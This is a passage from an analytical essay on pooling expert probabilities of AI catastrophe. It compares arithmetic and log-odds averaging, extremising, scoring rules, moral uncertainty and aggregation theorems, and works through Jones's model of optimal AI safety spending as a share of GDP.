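Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived an extremising factor from theory, for cases in which each further forecast adds less information than the last. For large panels it is about 1.73, the square root of 3. They apply it to the pooled forecast's distance from a baseline, which need not be 50%. Sevilla tried this on Metaculus with a baseline of 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", and got the best scores of any rule he tested, 0.106 (Brier) and 0.340 (log). With a baseline of 50%, the scores were 0.111 and 0.351. He acknowledged that nobody could have known the 36% in advance.

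An AI catastrophe has no such baseline. In the running example, the geometric mean of odds is 0.66% before extremising, and the table applies a factor of 1.73 to it.

| Baseline | Extremised probability | Expected loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.017% | $1,700 |
| 1% | 0.49% | $49,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | $261,000 |

The extremised figure varies by a factor of about 150 and can be higher or lower than the original. A planner who extremises AI forecasts away from 50%, as the usual formula does, assumes that the experts started from an even chance of catastrophe and then found evidence against it.

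### Why calibrated experts can favour log-odds

The geometric mean's lead could have causes other than underconfidence. In a commenter's simulation under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, experts look at one changing probability at different times, and averaging log-odds does better even though every expert is perfectly calibrated. Mennen first thought the experts were overconfident, but the commenter pointed out that the probability has no predictable drift, so its current value is always the right forecast of the outcome.

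A planner would do best here to copy the expert who looked last, who is probably the one with the more extreme report. In a two-step version, the probability starts at 50% and later moves to either 90% or 10%. If one expert says 50% and another says 90%, the second must have looked later, so the right answer is 90%. The arithmetic mean gives 70% and the geometric mean of odds gives 75%, which is closer. If the later figure is 99% instead, the arithmetic mean gives 74.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 91%. Larger movements therefore widen the gap between the two rules, as they did in the simulation.

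The result can reverse when the starting probability is low. Suppose one expert forecasts early, when the probability is 1%, and another forecasts later, after it has moved to either 20% or 0.1%. For the 1% to be calibrated, the probability must rise to 20% about 4.5% of the time.

| Late expert's forecast (the right answer) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
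| 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.32% |

The geometric mean of odds is closer to the right answer in the second case, which is far more common. But its error in the first case is so large that the arithmetic mean has better average Brier and log scores, and less than half the average squared error from the right answer. The simulation supports log-odds pooling when the experts started near 50%, a reasonable assumption for many Metaculus questions but a strange one for human extinction. The simulation's author considered such models weak evidence about which rule to use, and thought the choice had to be based on data about the kind of question at hand.

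### Tests with language models

Newer tests use language models as forecasters, which lets researchers score many more forecasts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts on open questions and scores them later. They sorted the models into 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and formed 1,121 pairs, leaving out each group's best model. They compared the Brier score of each pair's pooled forecast with the scores of its two members and of the group's best model.

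| Pooling rule | Pairs at least as good as both members | Pairs within 5% of the group's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65.7% | 30.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| Weighted sum of probabilities, weights learned from other questions | 95.7% | 65.1% |
| Weighted sum of log-odds, weights learned from other questions | 91.2% | 41.7% |

The two simple rules perform similarly, and each leads in one column. Learning the weights makes a much bigger difference, and the pool of probabilities then does better than the pool of log-odds. One possible reason is that the weights don't have to add up to 1. If the models overestimate most events, smaller weights on the probabilities can correct this, while smaller weights on the log-odds only pull every forecast towards 50%.

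Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also found that learned weights beat the simple rules. He asked 15 language models about 254 questions from the prediction site Manifold, trained his aggregators on 160 of them, and scored them on the 94 that resolved after the models' training data ended. One aggregator was a simple regression, which in effect learns a weight for each model. It had a lower Brier score than every individual model, the median, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. But for AI catastrophe, there are no past outcomes from which to learn such weights.

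Results conflict on whether extremising improves accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system made of language models, reports that extremising significantly improved accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that multiplying the log-odds of each pooled forecast by 1.73 raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is 1.7% worse. Extremising corrects forecasts that are too close to 50%, so it will help some systems and harm others.

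### A pooling rule for each score

The score used to judge forecasts may itself favour a pooling rule. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden show how scores correspond to pooling rules. Suppose a planner has forecasts of 20% and 1%, and no idea which expert is better. The planner could pick an expert at random and use that forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden look for the pooled probability that guarantees the largest improvement in score over this random choice, whether or not the event happens. For the Brier score, it is the arithmetic mean, here 10.5%. For the log score, it is the geometric mean of odds, here 4.8%.

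| Score | Pooling rule | Improvement if the event happens | Improvement if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Arithmetic mean | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Brier | Geometric mean of odds | −0.097 | 0.018 |
| Log | Arithmetic mean | 0.854 | 0.006 |
| Log | Geometric mean of odds | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The guaranteed gain is the smaller number in each row. Under the Brier score, the geometric mean of odds does worse than a random expert if the event happens. Under the log score, the arithmetic mean gains a lot in one case, but its guaranteed gain is less than a tenth of that of the geometric mean of odds.

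For each scoring rule, the matching pooling rule averages the slopes of the expected score at the experts' probabilities and converts the result back to a probability. A forecaster who states the true probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which has the slope 1 − 2p, so averaging the slopes gives the arithmetic mean. The slope of the expected log score is minus the log-odds of p, so the same method gives the geometric mean of odds. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, calls the general method quasi-arithmetic pooling.

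Despite this guarantee, the arithmetic mean may get a worse Brier score in practice. On Metaculus it did worse under both the Brier and log scores, and Neyman said he would have predicted this. The guarantee covers the worst case, whatever the forecasters know, while a test measures the average over real questions. He advised choosing the scoring rule and the pooling method on the same grounds. For example, caring about the difference between 0.01% and 1% is a reason both to use the log score and to pool in log-odds.

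### From scores to decisions

The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from yes-or-no decisions based on the forecast, taken over every possible break-even probability. In Tammet and colleagues' explanation, someone can pay a cost c to prevent a loss of 1, and does so whenever the forecast is above c. Compared with a person who knows the outcome in advance, they waste c if they pay and the event doesn't happen, and lose an extra 1 − c if they don't pay and it does. Adding up these losses over all values of c, with some weight on each, gives the score.

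The Brier score weights every break-even probability equally, so only a hundredth of its total weight is on those below 1%. The log score weights a break-even probability c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 10,000 at 0.01%. A planner whose decisions depend on small probabilities should therefore rely more on the log score.

Suppose a measure costs $100,000 a person and prevents a loss of $10 million a person, so it breaks even when the probability of that loss is 1%. The planner faces 1,000 separate decisions of this kind, and the true probability is 3% each time. As in the running example, one pooling rule gives 5.2% and the other gives 0.66%.

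| | Arithmetic mean, 5.2% | Geometric mean of odds, 0.66% |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Pay every time | Never pay |
| Expected total cost | $100 million | $300 million |
| Average Brier score | 0.0296 | 0.0296 |
| Average log score | 0.141 | 0.157 |

The Brier scores are almost equal because the two forecasts miss 3% by nearly the same distance, one from above and one from below. The log scores differ by about 12%. But the lower forecast is on the wrong side of the 1% break-even, and a planner who follows it ends up with three times the cost. If the true probability were 0.3%, never paying would cost $30 million and paying every time would still cost $100 million, so the geometric mean of odds would be the better guide. At a break-even of 10%, the planner would refuse to pay under either rule, so the choice between them wouldn't matter.

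A pooling rule can therefore have the best average score and still do badly at the break-even probability a planner faces. When Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources with independent evidence, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds both led to the same choices as the correct rule at a break-even of 50%. At 20% and 80%, both led to avoidable losses.

### How far the records reach

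In tests on questions like those on Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds did slightly better than the arithmetic mean, and pooling with good weights seems to do better than either. These questions differ from AI catastrophe in ways that matter for the choice between the rules. More than a third of them resolved "yes", as did about half of the 208 Manifold questions in Douven's first batch.

Simon M's calculation also contains no forecasts below 1%, because its scale runs from 1% to 99%. On that scale, the running example's forecasts would be 1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean would be 5.6% and their geometric mean of odds 2.6%, so the gap between the two averages would shrink from nearly eightfold to about twofold. The Metaculus record therefore cannot show whether a forecast of 0.01% deserves the influence that log-odds pooling gives it, which is the main point in dispute for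 AI risk. This adds to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that we can learn much about extinction from a good record on ordinary questions.

Waiting for AI forecasts to resolve won't fill the gap either. Nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction that came true, so every extinction question in the record will have resolved "no", and the lowest forecast will always score best. When every expert's forecast is below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so it would score at least as well on these questions even if it were far too low.

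Forecasts of a catastrophe that left survivors could in principle be scored, but one period without a catastrophe would help very little in choosing between pooling rules. The chance of no catastrophe is 94.8% if the arithmetic mean of 5.2% is right and 99.3% if the geometric mean of 0.66% is right, so that outcome would favour the geometric mean by odds of only 1.05 to 1.

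## When the size of the loss is disputed as well as its probability

The calculations so far have valued the loss from an AI catastrophe at $10 million for each person now alive, leaving out everyone who would have been born later. On a present-lives view of extinction, this is correct, because only the people who die lose anything. On a future-lives view, extinction also prevents the lives of all later generations, so the loss could be hundreds or millions of times larger. A planner who is unsure which view is right faces moral uncertainty, which no forecasting record can reduce. The same choice arises in economic models of AI risk. Jones's model supports more spending when it includes future people, while a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes only people alive today.

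### Averaging over moral theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should handle doubt about ethics the same way as doubt about facts. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is how strongly that theory supports choosing it. To follow their rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, a planner multiplies each theory's figure for an option by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be right), adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

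For an AI catastrophe this means averaging twice, once over forecasters and once over moral theories. Let wᵢ be the weight on forecaster i, cⱼ the credence in theory j, and Lⱼ the loss according to that theory. If the planner's credence in each theory does not depend on which forecaster is right, then:

expected loss = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) × (c₁L₁ + … + cₘLₘ)

The first bracket is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and the second is the average loss. The formula is still linear in each probability, so on the mixture reading a planner who is unsure about ethics needs the arithmetic mean just as a planner who is sure does. Sevilla doubts the mixture reading, and the formula does not settle that dispute. He would multiply the average loss by the geometric mean of odds, and his expected loss would still be about an eighth as large.

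But the average loss affects how much the pooling rule matters. The table shows this for a safety measure that costs $50,000 a person and halves the risk. It uses the running example's pooled probabilities of 5.2% (arithmetic mean) and 0.66% (geometric mean of odds).

| Planner's view of the loss | Average loss per person | Break-even probability | Verdict at 5.2% | Verdict at 0.66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
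| Present lives only | $10 million | 1% | Adopt | Reject |
| 10% credence that it is 100 times as large | $109 million | 0.09% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.1% credence that it is a million times as large | $10 billion | 0.001% | Adopt | Adopt |

If the measure costs $50,000 under both views, a planner with even a modest credence in the future-lives view adopts it under either pooling rule. But if the measure delays benefits of AI that would also reach later generations, its cost is also higher under the future-lives view, and the break-even probability may not fall.

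The argument for this approach is that doubts about biology don't need a special decision rule, so it would be arbitrary to have one for doubts about ethics. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think the case is even stronger because people may not know which kind of doubt they have. In their example, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral question. If each kind of doubt required its own rule, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

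One objection is that moral truths hold necessarily, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true. One reply is that mathematical truths are necessary too, yet someone who has not worked out the 1000th digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7.

Under a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, the planner follows whichever theory they find most likely. The rule ignores the stakes, so a planner who is 51% confident in the present-lives view would give the other 49% no influence. The result also depends on how the planner counts theories. Suppose a planner has 60% credence in the present-lives view and 40% in the future-lives view, then notices that the present-lives view has two versions, which differ only over how much animals matter, and gives each 30%. The future-lives view is now the favourite, and the estimated loss rises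 a hundredfold although the planner has learned nothing about AI or future people.

### Theories without a common scale

To average over theories, a planner needs to know how a unit of value in one theory compares with a unit in another. In the table above, the two views share a unit because both value a present life at $10 million. Other theories have no common unit. For example, a theory that forbids killing one person to save two has no exchange rate between that prohibition and the welfare of future generations.

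One remedy is to rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same under each. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A grant-maker is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans, and values four applications as follows.

| Application | If all sentient creatures matter | If only humans matter |
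|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If the grant-maker thinks the two theories are equally likely and has received only the first three applications, rescaling gives disease eradication an average score of 0.70 and the other two 0.50 each. Adding the rat research, which nobody would fund, widens the first theory's range from 10 to 70, so cash transfers now win with 0.93 against 0.91 for disease eradication. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the grant-maker can prevent this reversal by measuring the range only over options that no other option beats or matches on every theory.

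Rescaling has a larger drawback for a planner who faces a single yes-or-no decision. With only two options, it makes the gap between them equally large under both theories, so the planner always follows the more likely theory, as under My Favourite Theory.

### Vast stakes and tiny credences

In the third row of the planner's table, a view with a credence of 0.1% accounts for 99.9% of the average loss. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Because there are so many, she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping insects, even though she thinks this is almost certainly worthless.

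For a planner in this position, the credence in the future-lives view matters more than the pooling rule, and surveys of AI experts contain no information about that credence. Cutting the credence from 0.1% to 0.01% divides the expected loss by ten, while switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the loss by about eight.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a related worry, that a small credence in a demanding moral view will always decide the matter. Their example is Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. They estimate that about $3,200 saves a child's life. Most people would think it wrong not to spend that much for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but are less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. From this they infer, very roughly, that giving is the better choice for someone with at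 least 10% credence in Singer's view, and that keeping the money could be better for someone with less than 1%. A tiny credence therefore isn't enough by itself, but only because the stakes are perhaps less than a hundred times larger if Singer is right than if he is wrong. Estimates of the value of all future generations have no comparable limit.

It is also unclear whether a planner should avoid fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule that avoids it is too timid, because a planner following the rule will sometimes refuse a slightly smaller chance of winning, however much larger the prize.

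### Bargaining between theories

Another way to limit a theory with vast stakes is to treat the theories as delegates to a parliament, an idea that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt credit to Bostrom and others. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives each theory a share of the planner's resources in proportion to the planner's credence in it and lets the theories' representatives trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining precise with a solution from the mathematician John Nash. The planner chooses the option a that makes this product largest:

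(U₁(a) − d₁)^c₁ × (U₂(a) − d₂)^c₂ × …

Here Uⱼ(a) is the expected value of option a according to theory j, cⱼ is the planner's credence in that theory, and dⱼ is the value the theory assigns to the outcome if bargaining fails. Multiplying one theory's values by a million multiplies the product by the same factor for every option, so the ranking doesn't change and the theories need no common scale. However, nobody knows what "failing to agree" would mean for moral theories. One choice for dⱼ is the lowest value theory j assigns to any available option.

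Suppose a planner divides a budget between hospitals and AI safety, with 90% credence in the present-lives view and 10% in the future-lives view. A dollar spent on hospitals does $2 of good on either view. If the probability of catastrophe is p, a dollar spent on safety does $20p of good on the present-lives view and $2,000p on the future-lives view. Each further dollar does as much good as the last.

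| Pooled probability | A safety dollar, present-lives view | A safety dollar, future-lives view | Average over the two views | Highest expected choiceworthiness | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | $1.04 | $104 | $11.38 | All to safety | 10% to safety |
| 0.66% | $0.13 | $13 | $1.45 | All to hospitals | 10% to safety |

Changing the pooling rule shifts the whole budget under expected choiceworthiness but doesn't change the split under the Nash bargain. The Nash split equals the planner's credences in the two views, because at both pooled probabilities the present-lives view favors hospitals and the future-lives view favors safety.

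The Nash product is a geometric average of the theories' gains, weighted by credence, so maximising it is the same as maximising the weighted average of their logarithms. This doesn't support pooling probabilities geometrically, because the average is taken over moral theories rather than probability estimates. Each U is an ordinary expected value, which is linear in the probability of catastrophe, so on the mixture reading the planner needs the arithmetic mean of the probabilities before the bargaining starts.

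Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. People who like to divide their money between causes usually want an actual division, but the Nash rule ranks giving safety 10% of the budget no higher than a lottery with a 10% chance of giving it the whole budget. The rule's recommendation also depends on which decisions the planner takes together. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Her credence is split equally between a utilitarian theory, which gives more weight to the choice about money, and common-sense morality, which gives more weight to the choice about killing. Under the Nash rule, she tosses a coin for each decision if she takes them separately. If she takes them together, she funds work on extinction risk and refuses to kill,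 following each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight. A government using the rule could therefore arrive at a different safety budget depending on whether it votes on that budget alone or as part of a larger package.

### When the pessimists also see higher stakes

The double average assumed that forecasts and moral views are unrelated. They may well be correlated among real experts, since people who care a great deal about future generations have more reason to study extinction. Suppose the five forecasters in the running example also disagree about the loss.

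| Forecast | Loss per person, in this forecaster's view | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 5% | $50 million | $2,500,000 |
| 20% | $100 million | $20,000,000 |
| Arithmetic mean | $36 million | $4,522,200 |

A planner who averages the probabilities and the losses separately multiplies 5.2% by $36 million and gets about $1.88 million. Multiplying each forecaster's probability by that forecaster's loss and averaging the five products gives $4.52 million. The difference is the covariance between the forecasts and the losses. If the most optimistic forecasters saw the highest stakes instead, with $100 million at 0.01% and $50 million at 0.1%, the average of the products would be $532,000, while the separate averages would still give $1.88 million. With the original forecasts, if a measure removes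 a hundredth of the risk and costs $30,000 a person, a planner who uses the separate averages counts a benefit of about $19,000 and rejects it, while one who averages the products counts about $45,000 and accepts it.

Averaging the products of each forecaster's probability and loss is right if each forecaster's two estimates form a single view that could be true. This makes sense when the size of the loss depends partly on facts about AI. For example, the forecaster at 20% may expect AI to kill everyone for the same reasons that they think it is likely to kill anyone. Averaging the probabilities and losses separately, then multiplying the averages, is right if being correct about AI is no evidence of being correct about ethics. A planner who believes this has no reason to ask AI researchers how much future generations matter.

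Averaging the probability and the loss separately can lead a planner to overrule every adviser. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 20% and the loss at $10 million a person, and another puts the risk at 0.2% and the loss at $1 billion a person. Both value removing the whole risk at $2 million a person, so both would refuse to pay $500,000 a person to remove a tenth of it. The planner averages the estimates to get 10.1% and $505 million, values removing that tenth at $5.1 million, and pays. If the planner instead pools the probabilities with the geometric mean of odds, the risk is 2.2% and removing a tenth of it is still worth $1.1 million. Both values are high because separate averaging gives weight to a combination that neither adviser accepts, a 20% risk of a $1 billion loss.

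### Theorems on combining beliefs and values

Economists have proved that this conflict is unavoidable. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) require the group's probabilities to depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. When all members have the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. It must also never choose a policy when everyone would prefer another one. The only rules that meet all these conditions copy one member's probabilities. The planner with two advisers would also have to take the values from that same adviser, because 20% of the average loss of $505 million is still $101 million.

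Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reaches a similar result starting from people's rankings of policies. If the group's ranking must respect unanimous preferences, only dictatorial rules work, and under a stronger unanimity requirement no rule works. Other solutions can exist when some members' probabilities or values are weighted combinations of the others'. A panel with widely varied opinions will rarely meet that condition.

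In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler reject the unanimity condition instead. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. They agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances, so society has no reason to endorse their agreement. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler add that tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken.

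Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require society to follow a unanimous judgement only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that the policies depend on. They prove that society must then use a weighted sum of its members' values and a weighted sum of their probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. Because the two advisers disagree about the risk, the planner can overrule them and should combine their probabilities linearly. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* also derives separate averages of values and probabilities, but from a different restriction, which counts a unanimous judgement only when it holds under beliefs that society considers reasonable.

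Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that a group that averages probabilities arithmetically doesn't learn consistently. His version of the duel has three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon and so wins.

| | First man's probability | Second man's probability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
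| First man is stronger | 85% | 15% | 50% | 51% |
| Second man is stronger | 5% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Second man has a better weapon | 10% | 70% | 40% | 37% |

Dietrich's second man doesn't fear death, so the group's average values are 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. At the start, the duel has a negative expected value under both arithmetic and geometric pooling. Then everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. If the group averages the men's probabilities arithmetically and then updates, the expected value is 0.08 and the group prefers the duel. If the men update first and the group then averages their new probabilities, the expected value is −0.19 and the group prefers no duel. With geometric pooling, the expected value is 0.01 in either order.

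Dietrich's theorem assumes that the group updates by Bayes' rule and that its ranking changes smoothly as its members' rankings change. The group must also respect unanimity, but only when all members agree on every probability. The only rules that meet these conditions add up members' values linearly and pool their beliefs geometrically. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's theorem and the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness also combine values linearly. The theorems do not determine the weights, so a planner who follows them still has to decide how much weight to give the future-lives view.

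The result also covers evidence that only one person has, provided every member's beliefs have some weight. Whether pooling dilutes that evidence depends on which probabilities the planner asks for. When expert A (initially at 20%) learned of a serious incident and expert B (at 1%) did not, pooling their probabilities of catastrophe in log-odds gave only 9.1%. If the planner instead asks for the probabilities of all four combinations of incident and catastrophe and pools those geometrically, the probability of catastrophe is 16.7%, the same as if both experts had learned of the incident. This is because expert A now gives zero probability to both combinations without an incident, and a single zero in a geometric pool rules an outcome out for everyone. An expert who was wrongly certain could rule out an outcome in the same way.

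Dietrich's theorem does not hold when there are only two possibilities, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe. Learning that one of them is false then settles the question, so the updating condition barely constrains pooling, and arithmetic pooling also satisfies his requirements. For a single yes-or-no forecast, log-odds pooling has to be justified by external Bayesianity, which also covers evidence that shifts the odds without ruling out either possibility.

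*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that a group has no good reason to insist on the updating requirement, under which pooling before or after updating gives the same result, when its experts start from different probabilities. It proposes a weaker requirement that is consistent with arithmetic pooling. This fits Mennen's view that an incident should change the experts' weights.

The two positive theorems lead to opposite decisions in the earlier case of two advisers who both put the total risk at 10%. One assigns 9% to AI escaping control and 1% to misuse, and the other does the reverse. Suppose a measure that halves the risk from each cause costs $400,000 a person, and the loss is $10 million a person. Both advisers calculate a benefit of $500,000 and want the measure. Under Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, the planner must agree, because the benefit depends only on a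 probability that the advisers share. Geometric pooling over the separate causes lowers the total risk to 6.25% and the benefit to $312,500, so the planner refuses.

Dietrich would call the advisers' agreement indirectly spurious, because their shared 10% rests on conflicting beliefs about causes. His example is people who all expect Brexit to harm the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers predicted harm and can be trusted, and others because they think those advisers denied it and were wrong. If everyone learned what the government's advisers had said, and nobody changed their view of those advisers' reliability, one of the two groups would stop expecting harm. But if the advisers on AI risk have each studied both causes and would keep a total of 10% after hearing the other's figures, their agreement looks like evidence about the total, and refusing the measure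 is hard to defend.

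## How the pooled probability changes recommended safety spending

How much to spend on AI safety depends not only on the probability of catastrophe and the value of the loss, but also on how much of the risk spending can remove and how quickly its returns diminish. Jones's one-line calculation, which valued removing a 1% risk at $100,000 a person, leaves out the last two factors. His paper then builds a model that includes them. The model assumes that developers will build advanced AI (an earlier model of his addresses whether they should) and solves for the share of GDP to spend on making it safe.

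### The terms of the model

One representative person stands for the whole population. During a period of T years, this person divides their income between consumption and safety spending. If a catastrophe comes, it comes once, at the end of the period, and kills everyone. The person chooses the amount of safety spending, x, that makes this sum largest:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here c is what remains for consumption and u(c) is the satisfaction it gives. δ(x) is the risk of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the person's later life if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and β discounts that value by 1% a year because it lies in the future. The person gives up some consumption now for a better chance of living the rest of their life.

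Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk along a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The pooled probability enters as the baseline risk, δ₀, which is the probability of extinction with no spending on safety. The removable share, φ, is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending would eliminate. The effectiveness of spending, α, determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α by asking what fraction, ξ, of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety.

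| Term | Baseline | Range in Jones's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Removable share, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |

At baseline, a year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money cuts it below 0.5%.

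The model measures the value of life in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 a person in 2023, so a $10 million value of life is about 180 years of consumption. Jones considers a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. That person will have only 30 years left when the risk arrives, so he reduces the figure by a quarter. After discounting, it comes to about 122 years of consumption.

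Spending is at its best level when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly as much as it costs in consumption. With the baseline values, this condition reduces to:

e^(6.93s) = 423 × risk × (1 − s)²

In this equation, s is the share of GDP spent on safety each year. The 6.93 is ten years times the natural logarithm of 2, because spending a year's GDP halves the removable risk. The 423 is 6.93 times the removable share of 0.5 times the 122 years. As s rises, the left side grows because the easy reductions run out, and the right side shrinks because people become poorer and, in Jones's model, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

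Solving it gives these results, which match the paper's:

| Baseline risk | Best share of GDP, each year for ten years | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 1%, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Each doubling of the risk adds about 7.5 percentage points to the best share, so spending rises roughly with the logarithm of the risk. The last row adds the welfare of one future generation as large as the present population. Jones values each of its members at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since they have their whole lives ahead of them, and describes this as equivalent to tripling the value of life. However, tripling the 423 would give 27.4%, not the published 29.5%, which fits a calculation that reduces the value of present lives by a quarter but not that of future lives.

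The best budget depends on the baseline risk and the removable share only through their product. A 1% risk of which spending can remove a quarter therefore justifies the same budget as a 0.5% risk of which it can remove half. If only a fifth of the 1% risk is removable, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 5.9%. That share rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk and 15.8% if it would remove 50%. At 80% it drops to 12.5%, because a smaller budget already removes most of the removable risk.

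### The running example in the model

The same equation gives a budget for each pooled probability in the running example. The right-hand column uses about 1,550 instead of 423, the value that reproduces Jones's 29.5%.

| Pooled probability | Present lives only | Counting one future generation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 5.2% | 33% of GDP | 46% |
| Median, 1% | 16% | 29.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0.66% | 11% | 25% |
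| Geometric mean of odds if the lowest forecast is one in a billion, 0.07% | 0% | 0.4% |

The arithmetic mean is nearly eight times the geometric mean of odds, but using it only triples the recommended budget. Both budgets are enormous. For comparison, Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* puts all investment in AI at about 1% of United States GDP and spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2%. A government that accepted Jones's baseline would therefore be spending far too little under either pooling rule, and the choice between the rules would not be urgent.

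In the bottom row, by contrast, a planner who pools in log-odds cuts the budget from 11% of GDP to nothing when one forecaster moves from 0.01% to one in a billion. Under the arithmetic mean, the budget stays at 33%.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also suggested replacing Jones's expected utility with the maxmin rule. In the running example, that would mean spending 46% of GDP for ten years.

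### Where spending stops

The budget reaches zero because the first dollar has a limited effect on Jones's curve and each later dollar does less, so if the first isn't worth spending, none is. At baseline the first dollar pays for itself only when 423 times the risk is more than 1, so the cut-off is a risk of 1/423, or about 0.24%. Jones gives a rougher version of the rule, in which spending stops when the effectiveness over the whole period (ξ × T, which is 5) times the expected value of the removable loss (0.6 years of GDP) falls below 1. The product is 3 at baseline but 0.3 at a risk of 0.1%, where Jones accepts that the best budget is zero.

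Published estimates fall on both sides of the cut-off. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 1.1% probability of extinction from AI by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 0.03%. Jones's 20-year version of the model, the closest match to that horizon, has a cut-off of about 0.2%. The experts' figure would justify spending about 11% of GDP a year, and the superforecasters' figure would justify none.

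The cut-off comes from the shape of the curve, and Jones's opening calculation doesn't have one. That calculation uses the elasticity of risk, the percentage fall in risk for each 1% increase in safety spending:

s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and Jones treats 1.8% of GDP as a plausible lower bound. In a July 2025 talk, Jones got the same 1.8% with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. If the elasticity stays at 0.01 however little the country spends, recommended spending is 8.6% of GDP with the arithmetic mean, 1.2% with the geometric mean of odds, and 0.12% with the version that includes the extreme sceptic. The budget is then almost proportional to the pooled probability and never reaches zero.

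If the elasticity is constant, the first few dollars are extraordinarily effective. Under Jones's curve, the elasticity is zero when spending is zero and rises to 0.275 at the baseline budget. Nobody has data on either shape. So a planner whose pooled probability is below 0.24% can conclude from this model only that safety research is not worth funding if it works as Jones's curve assumes.

### Reading the 8.1% average

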